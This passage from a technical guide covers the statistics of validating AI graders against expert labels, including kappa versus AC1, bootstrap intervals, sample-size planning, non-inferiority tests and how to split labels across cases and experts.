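The useless grader's AC1 is 0.76, almost as high as the real one's. Vach and Gerke describe a similar example in which two raters each pass 90% of cases and agree on 80%. This is the lowest agreement possible at those pass rates, because the raters never fail the same case. AC1 is again 0.76, and kappa is −0.11.

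Supporters of AC1 often cite *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, in which pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders. For some disorders, kappa was 0 and AC1 was between 0.86 and 0.89. The gap isn't necessarily a failure of kappa. Ten patients would produce a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89 if one clinician diagnosed the disorder in one patient and the other in none, and we couldn't tell from such data whether either clinician recognises the disorder.

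AC1 is thus a poor choice for judging whether a grader can find bad work. Teams that report it shouldn't attach Landis and Koch's grades, which *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also calls inappropriate. No single coefficient is enough, and Vanbelle and colleagues recommend reporting several, along with each rater's share of positive verdicts. The simplest way to do this for a grader is to publish the four cells of the table, from which readers can calculate any coefficient they prefer.

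### Formula or bootstrap

The interval from 0.38 to 0.78 assumes that kappa is roughly normally distributed across samples. Kappa can't exceed 1, so this assumption fails when agreement is very high or the set is small. Vanbelle and colleagues report that such intervals generally work well, except with two raters and fewer than 30 cases, or with coefficients above about 0.90. In their example, two obstetricians classified 20 recordings of fetal heart rates as normal or abnormal. Kappa was 0.69, and the interval ran from 0.38 to the maximum of 1.

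In those situations, they suggest either the Fisher transformation or the bootstrap. The Fisher transformation stretches the scale near 1, calculates a symmetrical interval on the stretched scale and converts the limits back. For the running example it gives 0.35 to 0.74, slightly lower at both ends than the ordinary interval. The bootstrap resamples the judgements, and each draw must keep the expert's and the grader's verdicts on a judgement together.

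Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, ran a large simulation comparing formula and bootstrap intervals for studies with several raters. They used a coefficient for two or more raters that is usually called Fleiss' kappa, but they call it Fleiss' K because it extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Unlike kappa, Scott's pi bases chance agreement on the average of the two raters' pass rates. They combined three sample sizes (50, 100 and 200 cases), three panel sizes (3, 5 and 10 raters), three numbers of categories (2, 3 and 5) and three levels of agreement. In the resulting 81 scenarios, the true value of the coefficient ranged from 0.40 to 0.93. They generated 1,000 datasets for each scenario and calculated two intervals for each dataset, one from a formula and one from 1,000 bootstrap samples.

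The formula's intervals missed the true value far too often in most scenarios, and samples of up to 1,000 cases didn't solve the problem. The bootstrap intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Their coverage was best with 200 cases and somewhat lower with three raters than with five or ten. Zapf and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use the formula at all.

They tested a different formula, so their verdict doesn't apply to the fuller one given above. The standard error they tested is valid only for testing whether the true kappa is 0. With two categories and R raters, it is √(2/(nR(R − 1))), whatever the level of agreement. The calculation treats every pair of raters as separate evidence, which is correct if all the raters guess but not if they respond to the same features of a case.

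In the paper's case study, four pathologists assessed 50 breast cancer biopsies. On two two-category measures, K was 0.88 and 0.66. The formula gave a half-width of about 0.11 for each, but the bootstrap intervals were wider, at 0.65 to 1.00 and 0.51 to 0.80.

Vanbelle and colleagues list Stata's kap command and the R package irr among the tools that still report this standard error for two raters, and warn that the resulting intervals tend to be too narrow. With one expert and one grader, whether the interval is too narrow depends on the data. In the running example, the test-only formula happens to give the correct standard error of 0.10. For the grader with a kappa of 0.43 and 95% of verdicts "met", the formula would give a half-width of 0.17 with 100 labels, when the correct half-width is 0.28. With balanced verdicts and a kappa of 0.80, the reported interval would be too wide.

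There is less evidence for the bootstrap with a single grader and a single expert. Zapf and colleagues did not simulate panels of two or sets in which one verdict is much rarer than the other. They cite an earlier simulation by Klar and colleagues, which covered two raters and two categories and recommended the bootstrap. For the running example, with 100 labels and a kappa well below 0.90, the formula and the bootstrap are both reasonable.

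Neither method works if the raters agree on every case. Both intervals then shrink to a single point, as the Wald and bootstrap intervals for an agreement rate do, and the Fisher transformation is undefined. The bootstrap also works poorly when one verdict is very rare. If only two of the 100 cases have a "not met" verdict from either rater, about 13% of the bootstrap samples will include neither case, and kappa can't be calculated for them. In either situation, the team should report Wilson or Clopper–Pearson intervals for sensitivity and specificity, which will show how few bad responses it has.

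### Planning for a half-width or a minimum kappa

A team can choose its number of labels to give kappa's confidence interval a certain half-width, or to show that kappa exceeds a minimum. Cantor traces both methods back to the 1969 variance formula. Both require the team to guess the true kappa and the share of responses that meet the criterion. The share is fairly easy to guess, because the grader's pass rate on thousands of unlabelled responses gives a rough estimate.

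If the expert and the grader both mark a share m of the judgements as met, the fuller formula simplifies to SE = √(v/n), with

v = (1 − κ) [(1 − κ)(1 − 2κ) + κ(2 − κ) / (2m(1 − m))]

When m is one half, v is just 1 − κ². The number of labels for a half-width h is

n = 1.96² v / h²

It is easy to confuse the full width of a confidence interval with its half-width when calculating sample size, as *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) does. Its example study has an expected kappa of 0.70, half of the verdicts positive and a "desired precision" of 0.05, defined as the width of the confidence interval. The paper uses an online calculator, which gives 784 observations. But the formula gives (1 − 0.49) × 1.96² / 0.05² = 784 when 0.05 is the half-width. The study would therefore produce an interval from 0.65 to 0.75, twice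 as wide as intended. An interval with a full width of 0.05 takes about 3,135 observations. At 12 minutes per label, the difference is 470 hours of expert time.

To show that kappa exceeds a minimum κ₀ when its true value is κ₁, with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, a team needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² v₀ / (κ₁ − κ₀)²

where v₀ is the value of v at the minimum. Monti and colleagues use a minimum of 0.60 and an expected kappa of 0.70, again with half the verdicts positive. Their calculator gives 503, and so does this formula.

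Both of their examples assume the most favourable split of verdicts. The next table repeats the calculations for more typical pass rates.

| Share marked met | Kappa 0.70, half-width 0.10 | Kappa 0.70, half-width 0.05 | Test of 0.70 against a minimum of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 196 | 784 | 503 |
| 80% | 314 | 1,256 | 800 |
| 95% | 1,091 | 4,361 | 2,751 |

Deliberately selecting more bad responses would bring the numbers closer to those in the top row, but both kappa and the agreement rate would then need a correction.

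The 100 labels in the running example don't show that kappa exceeds even a modest minimum of 0.40, because the lower end of the interval is 0.38. To have an 80% chance of showing that it does, the team would need about 310 labels if the true kappa is 0.58, or about 110 if it is 0.70. Before paying for more labels, the team should consider whether it needs a minimum kappa. One makes sense if a contract or journal requires it, or if the team wants to predict how many expert labels the grader can save. If the team is mainly concerned about bad responses getting through, a minimum specificity addresses that more directly.

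### Scores with more than two levels

Some graders give a score, such as 1 to 5, instead of a verdict of met or not met. If the expert gives a 5, ordinary kappa counts a 4 from the grader as just as wrong as a 1. Weighted kappa counts larger differences more heavily, using weights that grow with the distance between the two scores (linear) or with the square of that distance (quadratic). It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance.

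The choice of weights can matter more than the sampling error. In an example from *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2024), two experts classified 33 fetal heart recordings as normal, suspicious or pathological. They agreed on 70% of the recordings and were one step apart on the rest. Kappa was 0.55 without weights, 0.66 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights. A team should therefore choose the weights before it sees the data and name them in its report. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend linear weights for studies of agreement. They prefer quadratic weights for studies of how well ratings distinguish between cases, because kappa then closely matches the intraclass correlation, a standard measure of reliability.

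The standard error of weighted kappa depends on every cell of the table, and a five-point scale has 25 cells, so no simple formula gives the number of labels needed. Vanbelle and colleagues use simulation. They specify the expected share of cases in each category, the expected agreement, the number of raters and a trial number of cases. They then generate 1,000 artificial datasets and count how many give a sufficiently narrow interval. If too few do, they add cases and try again.

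In one example, researchers expect a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.75 and want an interval with a full width of at most 0.20. With five raters, 81% of the simulated datasets met this target at 30 cases and 99% at 50. So few cases are enough because all five raters judge every case. A team with one expert and one grader can run the same simulation with two raters, but it would probably need considerably more cases.

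## Using agreement between experts as the yardstick

A minimum such as 80% agreement or a kappa of 0.6 can be too easy for one criterion and impossible for another, because experts agree with each other more on some questions than on others. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a grader and three senior physicians on several kinds of medical criteria. On clinical calculations, the grader's kappa was 0.94 and the physicians' ranged from 0.92 to 0.94. On whether a response had applied medical evidence correctly, the grader's kappa was 0.70 and the physicians' ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. A minimum of 0.75 would have rejected the grader and all three physicians on the evidence criteria, but on calculations it would have accepted a grader much worse than any of them.

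### Why physicians disagree

HealthBench is a benchmark that scores health advice from language models against written criteria, and it includes physicians' verdicts on whether responses meet them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, which 186 physicians gave on 34 criteria. A case is one criterion applied to one response, and 94% of the 29,511 cases have verdicts from exactly two physicians. The physicians didn't all give the same verdict in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of their verdicts were "met", two physicians would disagree about 35% of the time by chance. Compared with that rate, the observed 22.5% gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

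A few unusually strict or lenient physicians don't explain the disagreement. Differences in leniency account for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most extreme physicians lowers the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A few bad criteria don't explain it either. Differences between criteria account for 15.8% of the variance in verdicts, because some criteria are harder to meet, but at most 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagree. None of the 300 comparisons between medical specialties was significant. A model that used features such as length and wording could barely predict disagreement, scoring 0.58 where guessing gives 0.50.

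Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variance in verdicts to noise in physicians' judgement of particular cases. This is too high, because their model has no term for the individual response, so the 81.8% also includes real differences in quality. Physicians disagree about 22% of the time, which can account for only 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18. Roughly a quarter of the 81.8% must therefore come from responses that physicians agree are better or worse than others.

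Missing information made the clearest difference to disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the prompts by type of uncertainty. The disagreement rate was 28.0% where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% where the prompt was clear but the medical question itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but a team can add missing context and clarify wording before it pays for more labels.

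### How often a perfect grader would agree with one expert

Suppose every judgement has a right verdict, and two experts each get it wrong at the same rate e, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

2e(1 − e) = 0.225

e = (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.225)) / 2 = 0.129

Each expert is wrong about 13% of the time. A perfect grader would disagree with an expert only when the expert is wrong, so it would agree with one expert on about 87% of judgements. A grader exactly as accurate as the experts would agree with them 77.5% of the time, so it would miss a target of 80%.

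The ceiling on kappa is lower still. If experts are as likely to fail a good response as to pass a bad one, and they pass 77% of responses, then about 86% deserve to pass. A perfect grader's kappa against one expert is then 0.57, so requiring a kappa of at least 0.6 would reject a grader that makes no mistakes.

More generally, if the grader errs independently at rate g, it agrees with an expert at a rate of 1 − e − g(1 − 2e). The table uses this formula to show how much the meaning of the running example's 86% depends on how often the experts err.

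| Experts disagree | Each expert errs | Perfect grader agrees with one expert | Error rate of a grader with 86% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 99% | 13% |
| 10% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| 22.5% | 13% | 87% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 18% | 82% | Impossible if errors are independent |

These figures depend on the assumptions. If one expert errs 5% of the time and the other 19%, they also disagree 22.5% of the time, but a perfect grader would agree with the first on 95% of judgements and with the second on 81%.

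Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because some responses are hard for everyone. In an extreme case, both experts toss a coin on 45% of the responses and are always right on the rest. They still disagree 22.5% of the time, but each is now wrong 22.5% of the time. As long as experts are at least as likely to be right as wrong on every response, and their errors on a given response are independent, the perfect grader agrees with an average expert between 77.5% and 87% of the time.

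A perfect grader can agree with experts less often than they agree with each other if the experts share a mistaken belief, such as one from an outdated guideline they all learned. These shared errors don't show up as disagreement between experts. Suppose they affect 10% of judgements, and the experts make enough independent errors on the rest to disagree on 22.5% of all judgements. A perfect grader would then agree with an expert 77% of the time, but a grader that made only the experts' shared mistakes would agree 87% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same experts would only make the team more confident in the wrong grader.

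### When more than one verdict is defensible

The calculation also assumes that a right verdict exists, which Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The three of them separately classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written rules as 13 language models. Depending on the study, pairs of them agreed on an average of 53% to 99% of the texts.

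The models tended to have trouble with the same texts as the people. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the models matched one person's label on about 89% of the texts where the other two people agreed, but only 66% of those where the two disagreed. The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts the people disagreed about. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that a human label shouldn't automatically count as correct when a model's label differs.

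The pattern doesn't prove that these texts have no right answer, because people and models would also struggle with the same texts if they were merely difficult. The three coders had no training or trial round, so they probably disagreed more than a practised team would. Better evidence comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who rewrote one study's rules to add clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Human agreement beyond chance rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64, although two of the weaker models got worse. Together with the HealthBench result on missing context, this suggests that a team should try to improve an unclear criterion before deciding that it is inherently subjective.

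Some ambiguity will remain. Suppose a second expert judges the 100 responses in the running example and agrees with the first on 88 of them, 74 as met and 14 as not met, and the two then discuss the other 12. If one expert concedes on a response, the team has found an error. If both verdicts still seem defensible on all 12, the pass rate has no single true value. The team can then report a range, as Nakamura and colleagues propose, which here runs from 74% to 86% and includes the grader's 78%.

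### A plain non-inferiority test

A team can test whether a grader is as good as another expert without knowing the right verdicts. It can use the first expert as the reference and compare how often the grader and the second expert agree with that person. With a non-inferiority test, the team then checks whether the grader's agreement rate could be lower than the second expert's by more than a margin fixed beforehand.

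Here the grader agrees with the first expert on 86 responses and the second expert on 88, a difference of −2 percentage points. Suppose that on four responses both of them differ from the first expert. The grader is then alone in disagreeing on 10 responses, and the second expert on 8. Only these 18 responses distinguish the two. If b and c are the two counts, the standard error of the difference is

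√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(18 − 0.04) / 100 = 4.2 points

The one-sided 95% limit is −2 − 1.645 × 4.2, or about −9 points. The grader passes if the margin is 10 points and fails if it is 5. (The same calculation works for two versions of a grader.)

To plan such a study, the team needs a guess at d, the share of responses on which exactly one of the two disagrees with the reference. If the grader is truly as good as the second expert, the number of cases for 80% power with a margin of δ is

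n = (1.645 + 0.842)² d / δ²

With d at 18%, a margin of 10 points requires about 110 cases, and a margin of 5 points requires about 445. Each case needs two expert labels, so the 5-point margin would require about 890 labels, or 178 hours of expert time at 12 minutes per label. The result would still apply only to this pair of experts, and another pair might agree more or less often.

### The alternative annotator test

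*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* avoids relying on one expert as the reference. It needs at least three experts and works as follows:

1. Leave out one expert. For each case, calculate the share of the remaining experts who agree with the grader, and the share who agree with the expert left out.
2. Count how often the left-out expert has the higher share and how often the grader does. Subtract the grader's count from the expert's and divide by the number of cases. This is the grader's shortfall.
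3. Use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the shortfall is smaller than a margin ε.
4. Repeat this for every expert, and correct for the number of tests. The recommended Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure limits the expected share of false wins to 5% and allows for the overlap between the tests.
5. Accept the grader if it wins against at least half of the experts.

With three experts and a met-or-not-met criterion, a case counts only if the grader and the left-out expert give different verdicts and the other two experts agree. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, the other two side with the left-out expert on 14 and with the grader on 10. The grader is then 4 points behind, with a standard error of 4.9. With a margin of 20 points, t is (4 − 20) / 4.9 = −3.3 and the p-value is below 0.001. With a margin of 10 points, the p-value is 0.11. To pass, the grader has to win against two of the three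 experts, which normally requires two p-values below about 0.018 after the correction.

The t-test requires at least 30 cases, and the paper recommends 50 to 100, which is 150 to 300 labels with three experts. The smaller figures assume a margin of 20 points, which the paper suggests for experts because their time is expensive. It suggests 10 points for crowd workers, which typically doubles the number of cases.

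The test's results show why a fixed threshold is a poor guide. On one task with 16 possible labels, people agreed with each other only 33% of the time, and two older models passed although they matched the majority label on 38% and 39% of items. On a task comparing chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items but failed, even with a more lenient margin.

But the result depends heavily on the margin, ε. In the paper's experiments, almost no model passed with a margin below 5 points, and nearly all passed with one above 30. A margin of 20 points is lax for a grader that will replace experts on important work. If an expert disagrees with the other two experts' shared verdict on 10% of cases, the grader can disagree with it on almost 30% and still pass.

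With this margin, even a grader that marks everything as met can pass. Suppose two experts fail the same 15 of 100 responses, and the third expert fails 13 of those plus 4 that the other two pass. Compared with the third expert, the grader loses on 13 responses and wins on 4, a shortfall of only 9 points, with a p-value of about 0.004. If the results for the other two experts are similar, the grader passes. The paper found a related problem in a set of summaries that people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. One weak model passed on consistency because it gave the top score about as often. The paper proposes giving more weight to the rarer labels when one label dominates.

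The extended test by Omar and colleagues handles both problems better. It measures agreement beyond chance, so a grader that always gives the most common verdict would sharply lower the panel's agreement. Its margin also shrinks as the experts agree more. To pass, a grader that replaces one of three experts may lower the panel's agreement beyond chance by at most 0.1 × (1 − R), where R is the agreement among the experts alone. The allowed drop is 0.01 if R is 0.90, and 0.06 if R is 0.36, which is roughly the experts' agreement in HealthBench.

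In simulations with 100 cases, this test accepted 88% of the graders that were more accurate than the humans. With 200 cases, it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate graders. On a set of images with known labels, it accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. However, when experts agree so little that R is below 0.1, even a grader that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when R is below 0.2.

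### A rule that is easier to pass with fewer labels

Zhao and colleagues checked their grader against physicians without using a non-inferiority test. They used 159 cases, three for each of 53 conditions, which gave 1,296 judgements. They compared the grader with the majority verdict of three physicians, and each physician with the other two, with a fourth physician deciding whenever those two disagreed. If physicians err independently at the same rate, both reference verdicts are equally accurate, so the comparison is fair.

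The grader's macro-F1, the average of positive and negative agreement, was 0.930, with a 95% interval from 0.915 to 0.945. The physicians averaged 0.904. The rule was to accept the grader if its score was no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its interval included their mean. The grader easily met the first condition but not the second, because its whole interval was above the physicians' mean.

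Rejecting a grader for being too good is harmless here, since either condition is enough. The bigger problem is that a small sample has a wide interval, which is more likely to include the experts' mean. The next table illustrates this by comparing a poor grader, which agrees with experts on 80% of the sample, with a good one, which agrees on 88%. It assumes that experts agree with each other exactly 88% of the time. The non-inferiority margin is 5 points, so the good grader's one-sided lower limit has to be above 83%.

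| Judgements | Poor grader's 95% interval | Interval rule accepts it | Good grader's lower limit | Non-inferiority test accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 61% to 91% | Yes | 73% | No |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | Yes | 78% | No |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | No | 82% | No |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | No | 84% | Yes |

A team with a poor grader does best under the interval rule by collecting few labels, whereas the non-inferiority test requires a team with a good grader to collect enough labels to show that the grader is good.

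The quartile condition ignores sampling error, and with only three physicians it depends heavily on the lowest score. The physicians scored 0.883, 0.913 and 0.918, which puts the lower quartile at about 0.90 by the usual method. If the lowest score had been 0.80, the lower quartile would have been about 0.86.

On all criteria together, the grader would also have passed a much stricter test. Even if its true score were at the bottom of its interval and the physicians' mean at the top of theirs (0.919), the grader would fall short by less than 0.005. The evidence is much weaker for critical errors, such as altered test results or misused thresholds, where the grader scored 0.906 and the physicians 0.930. The grader's interval on these criteria, 0.825 to 0.970, includes the physicians' mean, so the interval rule would accept the grader on them alone, but the interval also allows for a shortfall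 of about 0.10. Although there were 297 judgements, the published scores imply that the grader correctly flagged only 14 critical errors and gave 6 wrong verdicts. If all 6 were missed errors, the grader missed 30% of the critical errors.

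## More cases, more criteria or more experts

Zhao and colleagues drew their 1,296 judgements from only 159 cases, about eight from each. If a response is ambiguous, or the grader misreads it, several judgements from that case can be wrong together. Formulas that assume independent labels then give an interval that is too narrow.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians handle this problem with the design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates the variance. If each case has m judgements and ρ is the correlation between two judgements on the same case,

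design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of judgements by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many independent judgements would be equally informative. For an agreement rate, ρ is the correlation between outcomes (match or mismatch) on different criteria for the same case. It measures how much more likely a mismatch on one criterion makes a mismatch on another.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to the Japanese health system. Two physicians per case independently judged whether a model's response met each criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 judgements for which both had read the same text, a kappa of 0.51. Scores were available for 78 cases, so there were about 11.7 judgements per case. Assuming ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 10.7 × 0.1 = 2.07, and the 911 judgements are worth about 440 independent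 ones. The half-width of the interval around 75.6% then grows from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points.

The next table shows the effective number for four ways of collecting 900 judgements.

| Cases × criteria | ρ = 0.015 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 × 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 300 × 3 | 874 | 750 | 563 |
| 75 × 12 | 773 | 429 | 209 |
| 30 × 30 | 627 | 231 | 93 |

However many criteria the experts judge, one case is never worth more than 1/ρ independent judgements, or ten if ρ is 0.1.

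### Resampling whole cases

A team that already has labels doesn't need to guess ρ. It can compute confidence intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole cases, with all their judgements, instead of single judgements. A case drawn twice counts twice. The method works for the agreement rate, kappa or any other measure of agreement. If several cases are responses to the same prompt, the bootstrap should resample prompts instead. With only 20 or 30 cases, the intervals tend to be too narrow.

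Hisada and colleagues used 2,000 such resamples to test nine grader configurations on 997 judgements from 77 cases. The reference verdicts came from physicians, with reviewers settling their disagreements. The best configuration, a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, had a kappa of 0.70. Its balanced F1 (the average of positive and negative agreement) was 0.851, with an interval from 0.826 to 0.874. Balanced F1 is almost the same as the agreement rate here because 48% of the reference verdicts were "met".

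This interval is only slightly wider than the one for 997 independent judgements. It implies a design effect of about 1.2 and a ρ of about 0.015, so assuming a ρ of 0.1 would have been too cautious for this grader. The design effect can be much larger in other data. Anthropic found that standard errors on popular benchmarks can more than triple when the calculation accounts for related questions, such as several about one passage of text. That implies a design effect of more than 9, at which 900 judgements would be equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones.

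All nine configurations scored higher against the settled verdicts than the physicians scored against each other (0.756). Another physician is a noisier reference than a settled verdict, so this doesn't show that the configurations are better than physicians. Against the settled verdicts, the physicians' own judgements scored 0.858 and 0.898, slightly above the best grader. Those two scores are somewhat inflated because the verdicts were settled starting from the physicians' judgements.

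Errors in the same direction within a case also distort its total score. Claude Opus 5.5 had nearly the same balanced F1 as the best grader, 0.850, but its case scores were off by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.144 for the best grader. The two physicians' case scores differed by 0.235. The sample size for a claim about case scores is the number of cases.

### Extra criteria are cheap

Once an expert has read a case, judging another criterion takes little time. Hisada and colleagues allowed each physician 15 minutes for a case with about 13 criteria, including time to review the criteria's wording. If the expert in the running example judged five criteria on each of the 100 cases, the team would have 500 judgements. With a ρ of 0.1, these would be equivalent to about 357 independent judgements, and the half-width of the interval around 86% would shrink from just under 7 points to 3.6.

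If reading a case takes r minutes and judging a criterion takes t minutes, the most efficient number of criteria per case is

m = √( (r/t) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

If reading a case takes as long as judging six criteria, the best number of criteria to judge per case is about 7 when ρ is 0.1 and about 20 when ρ is 0.015. When a rubric has more criteria than this, the expert can judge a random selection of them on each case and spend the time saved on new cases.

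The formula applies when the team wants one figure for all criteria together. If every case has the same ten criteria, the team learns little about agreement on an eleventh, however many cases it adds. A grader that misunderstands one criterion will also get it wrong on case after case, so the team should report agreement on each criterion as well as the overall figure.

### 300 cases labelled once or 100 labelled three times

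More experts per case can make the reference verdict more accurate. Suppose each expert errs on 13% of judgements, the rate worked out earlier from HealthBench, and that their errors are independent. A majority of three is wrong when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.13² × 0.87 + 0.13³ = 0.046

So a majority of three experts errs 4.6% of the time, and a majority of five would err 1.8%. But 300 labels cover only 100 cases with three experts per case, compared with 300 cases with one. The table compares these two plans for a grader that errs on 10% of judgements, independently of the experts. Its last row adds a second grader that errs on 5%.

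| Aim | True value | 300 cases, one label each | 100 cases, three labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with one expert | 80% | 80% ± 4.6 points | 80% ± 5.8 points |
| Agreement with the verdict experts would settle on | 90% | 80% ± 4.6 points | 86% ± 6.7 points |
| Chance of picking the better grader | – | 96% | 89% |

If the aim is to predict what one expert would say, one label per case is better. Three labels on a case share the same response and the same grader verdict, so the comparisons between label and verdict are correlated, at 0.30 in this example. The design effect is therefore 1.6, and 300 labels on 100 cases provide only as much information as 187 cases with one label each.

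A team that already has three labels per case should compare the grader with each expert separately and average the results. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) proves that this gives an unbiased estimate of agreement with a random expert, whereas comparing the grader with the majority vote can distort the estimate. Suppose 60% of experts would pass each response and the grader passes everything. The grader agrees with a random expert 60% of the time, but it agrees with the majority of three experts 65% of the time and with the majority of a very large panel almost always. Resnick and colleagues recommend comparing the grader with one expert at a time whenever a question has no objective answer, or when errors on clear cases do more harm than errors on borderline ones.

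**Finding the verdict experts would settle on.** If a right verdict exists, single labels understate this grader's accuracy by 10 points. Labeling 3,000 cases would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Using the majority of three experts' labels on each case reduces the understatement to about 4 points. The team can get the same verdicts with fewer labels by asking a third expert only when the first two disagree, so 300 labels cover about 135 cases.

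In theory, the team could keep the single labels and correct for the experts' 13% error rate, which would give 90% ± 6.2 points. The correction works only if the grader's errors are unrelated to the experts'. Resnick and colleagues consider that assumption unsafe and give an example in which human labels are 90% accurate and a classifier matches 90% of them. The classifier could be perfect, or only 80% accurate and repeat every human mistake.

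Voting fails in the same situation, because it can't remove errors that experts share. It also doesn't help when experts are guessing. In the earlier extreme case, where they toss a coin on 45% of responses, a majority of three is wrong 22.5% of the time, as often as one expert. Resnick and colleagues prove that no panel size guarantees the same score as the unknown right verdicts would give. They advise using the right verdicts for at least part of the set if these eventually become known, as when a biopsy confirms a diagnosis.

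**Choosing between two graders.** Noisy labels are less of a problem here because they affect both graders. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that for large enough budgets, one label per case gives the best chance of identifying the better of two classifiers. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception. If q is the accuracy of one expert, a majority of three increases the expected gap between the two scores by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is 1.23 for q = 0.87 and cannot exceed 1.5. But with the same number of labels, using three per case leaves a third as many cases, which increases the noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

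The result doesn't hold if experts make more errors on the cases that the better grader gets right, for example because the worse grader has learned the experts' mistakes. Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for cases that are expensive to obtain, and long agent runs could be such cases.

### What studies of real labels found

Most evidence from real labels favours more cases. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that system rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated 15 budgets for predicting how a panel would label emotions. At all 15 budgets, spreading the labels over more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was significant at 14. Additional labels on the same item still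 helped, but by less each time. In one collection of recordings, the first additional vote reduced prediction error by 0.58 (in log-loss) and the next by 0.22.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, seem to disagree, concluding that more labels per item are often a better use of the budget. They fitted simulations to five sets of human labels and looked for the smallest budget that could reliably tell two models apart. When they scored the models against the most common human answer, one or two labels per item worked best on all three sets with two or three categories. More than ten labels per item were better mainly when the score compared the full spread of human answers with the spread of the model's answers. A team that only needs a verdict of met or not met doesn't need that spread, unless it wants its grader to predict how divided experts will be.

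It is still better to split the cases among several experts, because each expert has habits, so labels from the same person are also related. Suppose the grader's agreement with individual experts varies with a standard deviation of 4 points. If one expert labels all 300 cases, the half-width for agreement with experts in general is about 9 points, and having that expert label more cases would not bring it below about 8. If six experts label 50 cases each, the half-width is under 6 points. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that simulations needed larger budgets once they tracked each rater's behaviour across items. On one set of safety ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

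A sensible plan for most teams is to divide the cases among several experts, collecting one label for most cases and a second for a random subset. The subset shows how often experts disagree, which the team needs to know to interpret the AI grader's rate of agreement with them. Dorner and Hardt also suggest first collecting several labels on a small sample to improve the instructions. For more complicated designs, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* describes generalizability theory, which splits the variance in a pilot study into parts due to cases, raters and other sources, then predicts how reliable the results would be with different numbers of cases and raters.

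### Running the grader again

Running a grader several times on the same case is cheap, but the repeats added little information in Zhang and Martinez (2026), *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. Seven open-weight models judged 250 answers ten times each under three prompts. On the 150 answers that were evenly split between right and wrong, the correlation between repeated verdicts was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts held only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. When a statistical model treated the repeats as independent, all 42 of its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value calculated from human labels.

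The best grader in the Japanese study behaved similarly. In three runs over the same cases, its balanced F1 was between 0.845 and 0.852, and any two runs gave the same verdict on 92% to 94% of judgements. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.7, so any number of reruns would give no more information than about 1.4 independent runs. Rerunning would average out the grader's random errors but not the errors it makes every time. Hisada and colleagues used the repeats to check consistency and would have excluded any grader whose runs agreed on less than 90% of judgements, but a grader that marked everything as met would pass that check with 100% agreement.

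## What recent grader validations can support

Many researchers use a grader without comparing it with an expert. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) screened 11,727 publications and included 49 studies that used language models as graders in healthcare. Of these, 13 (26.5%) involved no human expert, 21 (42.9%) involved 1 to 4, 10 involved 5 to 19, and only 5 involved 20 or more. In 36 studies, nobody tested the grader for biases such as a preference for longer answers. GPT models were the only graders in 27 studies. If a GPT model also wrote the text, the grader may miss errors that both models make, and researchers need expert labels to find them.

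The review gives the number of experts but not the number of labels. Three physicians could have labelled 30 cases or 3,000, so readers have to check each study to work out how precise its agreement figure is.

### Five validations from 2026

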